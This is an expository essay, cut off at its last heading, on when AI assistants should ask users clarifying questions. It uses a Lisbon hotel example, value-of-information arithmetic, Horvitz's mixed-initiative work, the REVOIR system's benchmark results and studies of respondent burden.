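# The limits of clarifying questions when a user's intent is indeterminate

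## What is a clarifying question supposed to fix?

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks a user, before or during a task, to settle something the request left open. An AI assistant might ask one when a user wants help with a trip, a purchase or a piece of code. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. The companies behind them encourage asking within limits. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, notes that an assistant rarely has complete knowledge of a user's intent, values or context, and tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, says more briefly that Claude should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

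Intent here means what the user wants the request to bring about, including preferences the user did not state. Often the user has a definite intent that the assistant doesn't know, and a clarifying question lets the user supply it. When the user has no definite intent, they may still answer the question, but the answer doesn't report an intent they already had.

### Four gaps in one request

Suppose a user types, "Book my parents a hotel in Lisbon for their anniversary." The wording is clear, and an assistant with access to a booking site could act on it within seconds, but it would have to decide many details that the request doesn't specify.

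The user knows when the anniversary falls but did not write it down, so the assistant can settle the dates by asking, or by checking a calendar if it has access to one. The budget is a preference, but if the user decided last week to spend at most €200 a night, they can report it as easily as the date.

The user may never have considered, however, which district of Lisbon would suit the parents. Some are central and lively, while others are quiet and a tram ride away. If the assistant asks "central or quiet?", the user may have no preference to report.

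Finally, the user wants the parents to be comfortable and also wants to keep the cost down, but has never had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The user knows what matters to them, but not whether a larger room with a view is worth another €60 a night. This differs from the unstated budget, although both concern money, because a user with a firm ceiling of €200 has already weighed comfort against cost.

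A conflict of this sort also differs from a request that nobody could fulfil. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give the example of a group choosing an apartment when none meets both the budget and the commuting limit. More information about the group's preferences cannot help, so the assistant should propose changing one of the limits. They would have an assistant ask only when every reading of the request is feasible and no single option is acceptable on all of them. A user who insists on five stars for €80 a night probably has the same problem as the apartment hunters, because hotel prices rule the request out. The user torn between comfort and cost does not, because Lisbon has hotels at every level between cheap and luxurious. A user can also have both problems. Once the assistant reports that no five-star room costs €80, the user has to choose which requirement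 to relax, and may discover that they have never made that choice.

A request is *underspecified* when its words fit several outcomes, whether or not the user has one of them in mind. A user has *indeterminate intent* when, at the time of the request, no fact about the user settles which outcome they meant. One source of indeterminate intent is an *unformed preference*, which is a preference the user does not yet hold about some feature of the outcome, often because they have never considered it. Unresolved conflicts are another source. A request that omits only the user's dates and fixed budget is underspecified, but the intent behind it is determinate.

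An assistant cannot tell from the wording which of these it is dealing with. A user who has arranged their parents' holidays for years and knows that their parents sleep badly near bars can type the same ten words as a user who has never looked at a map of Lisbon. The assistant also cannot assume that users know their budget but not which district they want, because plenty of people have no budget until they see prices.

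A small experiment supports this. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent that asked them about each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could answer each question or indicate that they first needed to see examples or read a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions outright, and gender was the only feature for which everyone gave the same kind of response. Because the screen offered help as an alternative to answering, participants probably found it easier to admit they had no view than they would in an ordinary chat. If so, answers in an ordinary chat would be more misleading, since people might give them without having a view.

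Users who are content to leave a choice open complicate the matter further. In *Position*, a paper comparing natural language with programming languages as ways of telling a machine what to do, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) separate several states that can lie behind a loosely worded request. The speaker may have a specific outcome in mind and count on the listener to work it out, or may have no conscious preference and discover one on seeing results. The speaker may also be delegating, which means adopting the listener's judgment within reason, or be truly indifferent because several outcomes would do equally well. Asked about districts, a delegating user, an indifferent user and a user with an unformed preference might all reply "I don't mind". The indifferent user will be happy with any district and the delegating user with a sensible one, but the user who had never thought about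 it may mind very much once parents complain about the noise.

### Retrieving an answer and forming one

When the assistant asks for the dates or the budget, it retrieves an answer the user already has. But the user may not yet have an answer about the district or how much comfort is worth, in which case they form any answer they give while replying.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers describing interactive AI systems and found that follow-up questions that look the same on the screen can serve quite different purposes. It calls a detail *underexpressed* if the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, and *indeterminate* if the user has no answer yet but would accept some alternatives and reject others if shown them. This distinction rests on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are normally partial: a person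 commits to an end and fills in the details as the time for action approaches. On that view, a user who has not thought about districts has done nothing wrong, because people usually plan trips this way.

A single message from an assistant can ask both for information the user has and for a preference the user may not have formed. In one of OpenAI's examples of a request that deserves a question, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The approved reply asks whether the card should be romantic, funny or a mixture, and whether there are any special memories to mention. The user already has the memories, but it is unclear whether they have a view on the tone.

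When a user's intent has not yet formed, "there is nothing to surface", as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put it in *DiscoverLLM*. In their example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the first draft wrong without being able to say why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, but the user does not know. The user then finds a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down revision too distant, and comes to want an essay that is restrained but still personally revealing only after several more turns.

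A user who rejects every emotional draft may have preferred restraint all along but lacked the words to say so. Kim and colleagues in effect assume this in their model, where the assistant can bring out only what the user is already disposed to want. They concede that real users may begin with no direction and form their intent entirely during the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. The distinction between retrieving an intent and forming one therefore depends on whether the user already had the disposition, which is disputed. The drafts may have helped the user find an existing preference, but if there was none, a different pair of drafts might have left the user wanting a different essay.

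An assistant has some evidence about whether a user's intent is indeterminate. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks for someone to look into a client's account by Friday, and a colleague responds with a risk analysis. The manager rejects it but cannot say what would have been right. In the next two exchanges, the manager asks first for a phone call to the client and then for a brief summary to take into a meeting. The paper proposes treating an intent as indeterminate when the speaker cannot answer a direct question and the request keeps changing.

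The test can fail in both directions. Some people have a settled preference but cannot put it into words. Ram and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and Anthropic's document mentions implicit standards that a user might not bring up even when describing their final goals, such as keeping a program in the language it is already in. The parents may need a hotel with a lift, and the user may take this for granted and never say so. The opposite error is harder to notice. A manager who had replied "oh, a client call" when first asked would have shown no sign of indeterminacy, even if the idea had only just occurred to them.

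### Grounding

The idea that an unsure listener should ask comes from the study of ordinary talk. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use *grounding* to mean the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. They begin with a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she says. "Yeah," he says, and she answers no. Clark and Brennan hold that the man had only presented some words, and did not succeed in asking anything, until she had shown that she understood. On the standard view, he asked his question the moment he uttered it. For Clark and Brennan, every contribution to a conversation needs both a presentation and an acceptance, and her "Have a car?" is part of the acceptance.

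People seek understanding only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so a friend hearing about the Lisbon trip over lunch doesn't need the dates, but an assistant about to charge a credit card does. Clark and Brennan also argue that speakers try to minimize the total work for both parties. This is why underspecified requests are so common and are not mere carelessness. Sending a rough request and letting the listener ask for what is missing can take less effort overall than working out in advance everything the listener might need.

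In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied about 48 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found that listeners stopped to fix a problem of hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners had the same three basic ways to do this. They could signal trouble in general ("Huh?"), ask about a particular part ("Who?") or offer an interpretation to confirm ("She had a boy?"), and they tended to pick the most specific one they could manage. The whole exchange was on average no longer than the utterance it repaired. An assistant that asks "Do you mean the weekend of the 14th?" is following an old and efficient practice.

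But repair presupposes that the speaker meant something. Clark and Brennan list the states a listener can be in, from not having noticed the utterance to having understood what the speaker meant by it, and their list doesn't cover a speaker who meant nothing definite on the point. If a user requests a booking without having decided on a district, the assistant can't know which district to book, even though it has understood the request completely. Its question about districts is phrased like a repair, but with no misunderstanding to remove, it is closer to what a friend does to help somebody make up their mind.

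Grounding can also mislead people by making them more confident than the exchange justifies. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat an assistant's clarifying questions as acts of grounding. They ran an experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing an apartment. Half of the participants answered two questions before seeing each recommendation. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including ones that the researchers had deliberately made to violate a stated requirement. A user who has just given the assistant dates and a budget may well feel that it understands the whole trip.

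### What else the assistant could do

Asking is only one of the moves open to an assistant facing the Lisbon request.

- It can state an assumption and proceed, as OpenAI recommends for a question about colleges in "Rochester", where the assistant should answer for the city in New York and add that the user may have meant another.
- It can show examples or drafts, say one hotel in the centre and one in a quiet district, and let the user react to them.
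- It can act and accept corrections, for instance by booking a room with free cancellation and changing it if the user objects.

None of these suits every gap. Showing a user two sample hotels will not establish the date of the anniversary. Ram and colleagues observe that designers often ask users to react to options even when the users already know what they want and could say it.

Clarifying questions have two limits. First, a question may not be worth the user's time and effort, even when they know the answer, because they have to read it, think and reply, and the reply may not change which hotel the assistant books. Decision theorists study this problem as the value of information. Second, the answer may not reflect what the user wanted when they typed the request. A user who replies "central" has given the assistant something definite to act on, but psychologists who study constructed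 preferences argue that people often put an answer together only when asked for one. In that case, "central" is not evidence of what the user originally wanted.

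## When is a question worth its cost?

Decision theorists value information by how much better a person can expect to do with it than without it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), as did Ronald Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea further back, to David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how far each would reduce the expected loss from a decision. An assistant's question is a small experiment in this sense, with the user's answer as its result.

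### The criterion

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the calculation in a form that suits an assistant. It uses these symbols:

- θ is a possible intent, and b(θ) is the probability the assistant gives it. The whole set of probabilities is the assistant's belief, b.
- a is an action that would finish the task, such as booking a particular hotel.
- U(θ, a) is the utility of that action, meaning how well it serves a user whose intent is θ.
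- q is a question, y is a possible answer, and p(y | q) is the probability that the user gives that answer.
- b_y is the assistant's belief after hearing y.
- c is the cost of asking, in the same units as U.

The expected utility of an action is its utility under each possible intent, weighted by the probability of that intent:

EU(a | b) = Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

An assistant that acts now should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Call that highest value V(b):

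V(b) = max_a EU(a | b)

If the assistant asks first, it can choose the best action for whichever answer arrives. The value of information is the average of those best values minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant should ask a question q when the value of the information it would provide, VoI(q), is greater than the cost of asking, c. If several questions pass this test, the assistant should ask the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most, use the answer to update its belief about what the user wants, and run the calculation again.

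VoI(q) is never negative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026), a paper on how programs should allocate effort before a decision, gives a short proof. Anyone who receives an answer can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so on average they can't do worse. Any argument against asking must therefore rest on the cost of the question or on errors in the assistant's probabilities.

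### The Lisbon hotel in numbers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the assistant has to choose between a central hotel and a quiet one, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the central one. A hotel that matches what the user wants is worth 10, and one that doesn't is worth 4, since the parents still get their trip.

Booking the central hotel now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, compared with 6.4 for the quiet hotel. If the user answers the question truthfully, the assistant always books the right hotel, which has a utility of 10, so the question is worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4. If asking lowers utility by 1, the assistant should ask.

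At 90% confidence, booking now is worth 9.4 and the question is worth only 0.6, so the assistant should book. A wrong guess loses 6 here, so the break-even confidence is about 83%. This threshold rises with the stakes. If a wrong guess lost 60, perhaps because the booking was long and non-refundable, the assistant should ask unless it was more than 98% sure.

Users also make mistakes. If their answers are right 80% of the time, an assistant that starts out 60% confident and follows the answer will book the right hotel 80% of the time, for an expected utility of 8.8. The question is worth 1.2, barely enough to justify asking. For an assistant that starts out 90% confident in "central", the question is worth nothing. Hearing "quiet" would lower its confidence in "central" only to 69%, so it would book the central hotel whatever the user said.

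The value of a question also depends on what else the assistant could book. If a hotel on the edge of the centre would be worth 9.2 to either kind of user, asking first would gain at most 0.8 over booking that hotel without asking. This fits the rule in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an assistant should ask only when no single option is acceptable on every reading of the request.

### Asking or being corrected

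Now suppose the user can correct a wrong booking and always does. Noticing the problem, writing back and waiting for the change reduce the value of the result by 2. Acting first then yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 9.2, while asking first yields 10 − 1 = 9. Acting first is better, even though a correction reduces the value by twice as much as a question, because every user would have to answer the question and only 40% would have to send a correction.

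With two options and these costs, guessing is on average at least as good as asking, because the assistant's better guess is right at least half the time. With ten equally likely districts, the first booking would be wrong nine times in ten. Corrections would then cost 1.8 on average, even if one message always fixed the booking, so asking would cost less.

The case for acting first depends heavily on the user catching mistakes. If the user notices only half of the wrong bookings, acting first yields 8.4 and the assistant should ask. Missed mistakes seem a real danger with the Lisbon trip, since the user won't be staying in the hotel and may not hear about the noise until the parents get home.

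### Help that nobody requested

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied the same reasoning to software that offers help unprompted. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something in response. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment.

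Horvitz gives each combination of response and user goal a utility between 0 and 1. The values in this table are illustrative:

| LookOut's response | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

When the user's goal is certain, asking is never the best response, but it is never a bad one either. Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule. The expected utility of acting is 0.4 + 0.6p, that of asking is 0.8 + 0.1p, and that of doing nothing is 1 − 0.7p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 80%, and acting is best above 80%. Horvitz describes these two thresholds as an instant guide to the right response, and LookOut let users set them directly.

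Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. Making mistakes easy to dismiss lowers it. If easier dismissal raised the value of an unwanted appointment from 0.4 to 0.7, LookOut's threshold for acting would fall to 50%, and the range in which it should ask would shrink by more than half.

Several of Horvitz's twelve principles follow from this arithmetic. A system should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals and act on expected value. It should use dialogue to resolve "key uncertainties", while considering how much a needless question would bother the user. It should also limit the harm from wrong guesses and give less specific help when it is less certain. When LookOut could not tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the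 user. An assistant unsure about Lisbon could similarly list a few hotels with free cancellation.

### Information that changes nothing

Many systems choose questions by a different measure, the *expected information gain*, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer. Dennis Lindley proposed it for experiments in 1956, borrowing from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Uncertainty here means entropy:

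H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y | q) · H(b_y)

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. Neither formula contains U or a, so expected information gain depends only on what the assistant believes. It is the same whether a wrong guess would ruin the trip or go unnoticed.

Suppose the assistant has chosen the Lisbon hotel and can ask one question about the room. It thinks the parents are equally likely to prefer a high floor or a low one, and a wrong guess would lose 0.2. It also thinks there is an 80% chance they prefer a double bed to twin beds, and a wrong guess about that would lose 6. A truthful answer about the floor would provide 1 bit of information and reduce the expected loss by 0.1. A truthful answer about the beds would provide 0.72 bits and reduce it by 1.2. An assistant that maximizes information gain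 would ask about the floor, even if every free room were on the second floor and the answer could not change the booking.

Tuisov proves that for any fraction, however small, there is a decision problem in which maximizing information gain selects an observation worth less than that fraction of the value of the best one available. Like the hotel room example, the proof uses one evenly balanced unknown that hardly matters and one lopsided unknown that matters a great deal.

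How much a clarifying question matters depends on what the result is for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant might ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, even though the food may seem the more natural subject.

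Some systems use an even looser measure and pick the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Such an answer may carry no information about the user's intent. *BED-LLM* (2025), which chooses questions by expected information gain, gives an example about a user's taste in films where the answer to one question is completely unpredictable but reveals nothing about which films the user likes. An answer can also reveal a lot about the intent without improving the outcome.

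Information gain equals the value of information when the task is to state probabilities and the score is logarithmic, as in some forecasting contests. Tuisov also proves that the value of an answer is at most L × √(I / 2), where L is the worst possible loss and I is the information gain in nats (about 1.44 bits each). For the Lisbon assistant at 90% confidence, the bound is 2.4 and the true value is 0.6. So an assistant can safely discard questions with almost no information gain, but it can't assume that an informative question is worth asking.

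The value-of-information formula accounts for only one question ahead. The answer to "Have your parents been to Lisbon before?" would not change the booking by itself, so the formula would give the question a value of zero. But a yes would let the assistant ask where they stayed and whether they liked it. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that a question can be useful mainly because of the next question it makes possible. A full calculation would include every possible sequence of questions and answers, which is rarely practical.

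### Where the numbers come from

Users don't give an assistant probabilities and utilities, so the assistant has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues prompted a language model to assign a probability to each possible intent, predict how a user with that intent would answer a question, and then revise the probabilities for each answer. They used only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that the model could consider every possible reply.

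In tests on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives were mainly assistants that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a fixed level of confidence. One test mixed two guessing games, with a correct guess earning 1 in the game about animals and 10 in the game about diseases. At a cost of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. The alternatives needed a different setting for each cost, whereas the value-of-information method needed only the cost as an input.

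The value-of-information method did worse when the cost per question was high. At a cost of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An assistant with accurate estimates should on average score at least as well as one that never asks, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the cost. The model probably overestimated what the answers would be worth. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the diseases carried the higher stakes.

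### REVOIR

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also account for the possibility that the assistant will be corrected. Their system, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an *assistance game*, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The user and the assistant share the same reward, but only the user knows the intent that determines it, so the assistant benefits from learning that intent, which it does from the user's messages.

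In the version for conversation, the players take turns and the user moves first with a request. The assistant can ask a question or act, and the user can answer, correct or end the conversation. The reward is how well the final result fits the intent, minus a deduction for what the user had to read, write or put up with. Once the designers fix a model of how users behave, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone. This problem is far too large to solve exactly, so REVOIR looks one exchange ahead.

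Take a user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. REVOIR proceeds as follows:

1. A language model lists up to five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. These weights are the belief.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each reading. The weighted average, less any cost, is the value of answering now if the conversation ends there.
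3. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it plays a user who holds each reading in turn and writes that user's reply. It then updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores it. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
4. If the user can respond to a wrong answer, the model also writes the correction that each simulated user would send. REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt, minus the cost of the correction, to the value of answering now. It multiplies this addition by the probability that a correction will be necessary, which it takes to be one minus the weight of the leading reading.
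5. REVOIR asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of answering now, and otherwise answers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the whole expected value after a reply, so the comparison in the last step replaces the subtraction in the formula above.

#### Ambiguous questions

The first benchmark was CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. Each question has several possible meanings, with an answer for each meaning. A language model played the user and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

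When GPT-5.4-mini ran the assistant and the first answer was final, REVOIR gave more correct answers than any version of ReAct, a common method in which a model writes out its reasoning before each action. Two systems that asked questions only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. One of them was a version of REVOIR that used expected information gain instead of the value of the answer.

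The advantage was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model for which the paper gives full figures. Answering without any questions scored 0.495, and a model that already had the right answer and only reworded it scored 0.619, so good questions could not add much. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions and 0.553 with between five and six, while the information-gain version never passed 0.540, even with nine. But ordinary ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, close to REVOIR's 0.544 with just under four. For this model, REVOIR's elaborate calculation reduced the number of questions needed compared with the information-gain version, but had very little advantage over simply letting the model decide.

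REVOIR's behaviour changed more clearly when users could correct a wrong answer. At its largest word budget, its questions fell from 5.6 per conversation to 2.6 and users sent 1.3 corrections, so the combined number of questions and corrections was lower than the number of questions before. At the smallest budget, the total rose slightly. The information-gain version asked about as many questions as before and also received corrections. Its best score was higher than REVOIR's, 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections to reach it, compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

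These savings depend on how reliably users object to wrong answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read logged conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it rejected. In six cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users would probably fail to object to some wrong answers, and the Lisbon arithmetic suggests that an assistant should then ask more than REVOIR does.

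More reasoning did not substitute for the calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before responding. Above the "low" setting, it rarely asked anything, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They attribute this to the models using the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question. All three are small models, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

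Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best without asking questions. Given the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. Such answers outscored every interactive method, partly because the grading did not penalize length. For a factual question, covering every likely reading is sensible and leaves little for a clarifying question to add, but an assistant asked to book a hotel in Lisbon cannot book every hotel the user might want.

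#### Household preferences

The second benchmark, ADAPT, puts an assistant in a simulated kitchen to prepare breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the result satisfies. The table shows results for people whose preferences were not among the examples available to the assistants:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
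|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The always-ask assistant asked about 22 questions for one breakfast. REVOIR without examples satisfied nearly as many preferences with a tenth of the questions. REVOIR with examples did better than always asking, but its instructions included some people's full preference profiles, which the always-ask assistant didn't have. For the people whose profiles were included, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences with 2.1 questions, while the always-ask assistant satisfied 52.1% with 22.2.

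The value-of-information rule explains only part of REVOIR's lead. The successful versions kept a separate probability for each preference. When REVOIR weighed complete sets of preferences, again without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. So how the assistant represented the person's possible preferences mattered at least as much as the rule for deciding when to ask. This makes sense, since an assistant that can't tell which preferences are uncertain has no good way to choose a question.

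### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula averages over possible values of θ and assumes that the user had a fixed intent, matching one of those values, when the request arrived. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this assumption into their tests. In CondAmbigQA, the simulated user's instructions include the words "You know what you meant". In ADAPT, a simulated person with no firm preference has to choose arbitrarily and tell the assistant that other options would also be fine, which is more candid than many real users would be. If the Lisbon user has never thought about districts, there is no true θ for the assistant to discover, and the meaning of the 2.4 figure depends on whether an answer made up on the spot counts as what the user wanted.

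The formula assumes that the assistant's list of possible intents includes the user's actual one. The Lisbon assistant considered "central" and "quiet". If the user actually wants the parents to be near a cousin in Belém, the assistant will assign no value to finding that out, and a multiple-choice question won't reveal it. The assistant may be 95% sure of "central" and book without asking. REVOIR can revise its list during the conversation, but only if something said prompts the revision. An open question such as "Is there anywhere they'd like to be close to?" guards against missing an unlisted intent, although the formula can't include the value of an answer the assistant hasn't imagined.

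**A user who can report it.** The earlier figure of 80% is based on random errors, but real errors may favour one answer. Suppose everyone who would prefer a central hotel says so, but four in five of those who would prefer a quiet one also say "central" because it sounds convenient. The question is then worth only 0.48, which is less than its cost, but an assistant that took the answers at face value would still value it at 2.4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who sometimes gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly", and it still performed well. However, an assistant can see that it has learned nothing from such a reply, while nothing in a confident wrong answer would show it that the answer is wrong.

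Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they describe as a first approximation. In REVOIR's question-answering test, the cost depends on the length of each message, and messages within the word budget have no cost, so ten short questions would add nothing. Neither approach bases its cost on measurements of how much people mind being asked. The real cost may also depend on timing, since *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came. At 60% confidence, the Lisbon assistant should ask if a question costs 1 and book if it costs 3, and only evidence about users can establish which value is closer to the truth.

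## What does being asked cost the user?

Answering an assistant's questions takes effort, and people tend to check its work less afterwards. Users notice the effort and can complain about it or leave. They may not notice that they are checking less, so their opinion of the questions is a poor measure of this effect.

### How many questions people answer

Researchers used to test question-asking shopping systems mainly on simulated customers who answered every question correctly. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested one on people recruited online. Each participant read an Amazon product description, which then disappeared from the screen. The system tried to identify the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it, and the participant could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, the system showed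 its sixteen best guesses. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

The system replaced mistaken answers with the correct ones from the product description for one group of 53 people, and used the answers as given for another group of 48.

| | Mistakes corrected | Answers taken as given |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
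| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Zou and colleagues attribute the longer conversations to participants' mistakes in answering, which skewed what the system asked and showed next. A wrong answer therefore made more work for the person who gave it, and it made the system look worse because its later questions seemed unrelated to the product.

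A few moments earlier, these participants had read a description of exactly what they were looking for, so they were recalling answers they already knew, under good conditions. Even so, only 73 to 78% of their answers were right, a little below the 80% assumed earlier for the Lisbon user. They had little sense of how often they were wrong. In the group whose mistakes the system corrected, 98% called the questions easy, although the group got about one in six wrong. Most of the wrong answers came from a few questions, so the wording was probably part of the cause.

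An assistant should not expect this much patience from its users, because the participants were paid and had a target to find. Each question took about seven seconds, so eleven took less than a minute and a half. A question about how much comfort is worth to one's parents takes longer to answer than "Is leather relevant to the product you are looking for?"

### Fatigue and careless answers

A tired user might stop answering, or keep going but answer badly. In the product-search study, the share of wrong answers stayed roughly level as the questions accumulated, which suggests that people stopped answering before they became careless. But if the most tired participants left early, the error rate among those who remained could have stayed level even though fatigue was making individuals less accurate.

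Survey researchers have long studied the demands that questions place on the people answering them, under the name *respondent burden*. In a 1978 paper with that title, Norman Bradburn listed four sources of burden: the length of an interview, the effort it demands, the stress it causes and how often interviewers approach the same person. Bradburn also argued that burden depends on how the respondent sees the task, so the same questionnaire can be a nuisance to one person and a pleasure to another.

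Respondents who find the work too demanding can *satisfice*, Herbert Simon's word for settling on a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991. A satisficing respondent may pick the first acceptable answer on a list, agree with whatever the question proposes, or say "don't know" to avoid thinking. Krosnick argued that people do this more when a question is difficult, and less when they are able and motivated to answer it well. Satisficing therefore doesn't require fatigue. A user who wants to get the Lisbon booking over with may answer "central" to the first question because that option is listed first and sounds fine.

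Fatigue lowers the quality of answers as well as people's patience, at least over a long questionnaire. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak (2009) told people invited to a web survey that it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and varied the order of the questions. The longer the stated length, the fewer people started and finished. Those who continued gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to questions that came late. Because the order varied, the content of the late questions can't explain the difference. An assistant normally asks only a handful of questions, so loss of patience is probably the larger problem there.

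An assistant would have trouble detecting careless answers from their speed. In the product-search study, slow answers were less often wrong, but right and wrong answers took almost the same time on average, 6.6 and 7.1 seconds. "Not sure" answers took 10.8 seconds. If people take longer to recognize that they don't know than to pick an answer, a hurried user will tend to pick one rather than say "not sure."

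### Poor questions

When a search engine shows a clarifying question above its results, people can ignore it, so clicks roughly indicate whether answering seemed worth the trouble. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that in a large search engine, general questions of the form "What would you like to know about…?" drew relatively few clicks, while specific ones such as "Who are you shopping for?" drew many more. Offering more than two answers to choose from made little difference to clicks.

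Users can't easily ignore a question when the assistant won't continue without a reply, but even questions they can skip can do harm. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that good questions improved people's searches and satisfaction, while poor and mediocre ones were worse than no questions.

In a later experiment, reported in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people web searches to carry out, with or without clarifying questions that the researchers had graded for quality beforehand. For somebody planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" and a poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Participants clicked an answer to about a quarter of the poor questions and nearly two thirds of the good ones.

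On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction averaged 3.00 in sessions with only poor questions, 3.33 in those with no questions and 3.65 in those with only good ones. These differences are only suggestive, because ratings varied widely within each group and the paper gives no significance test for them. The two experiments agree about good and poor questions, but sessions with only middling questions averaged 3.63, which conflicts with the 2023 finding that such questions do harm.

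A good question did little to make up for a poor one before it. Sessions with that sequence averaged 3.04, barely above the 2.97 for sessions with one poor question after another. If this pattern is real, a poor question also reduces the user's goodwill toward the next one.

### Counting the people who leave

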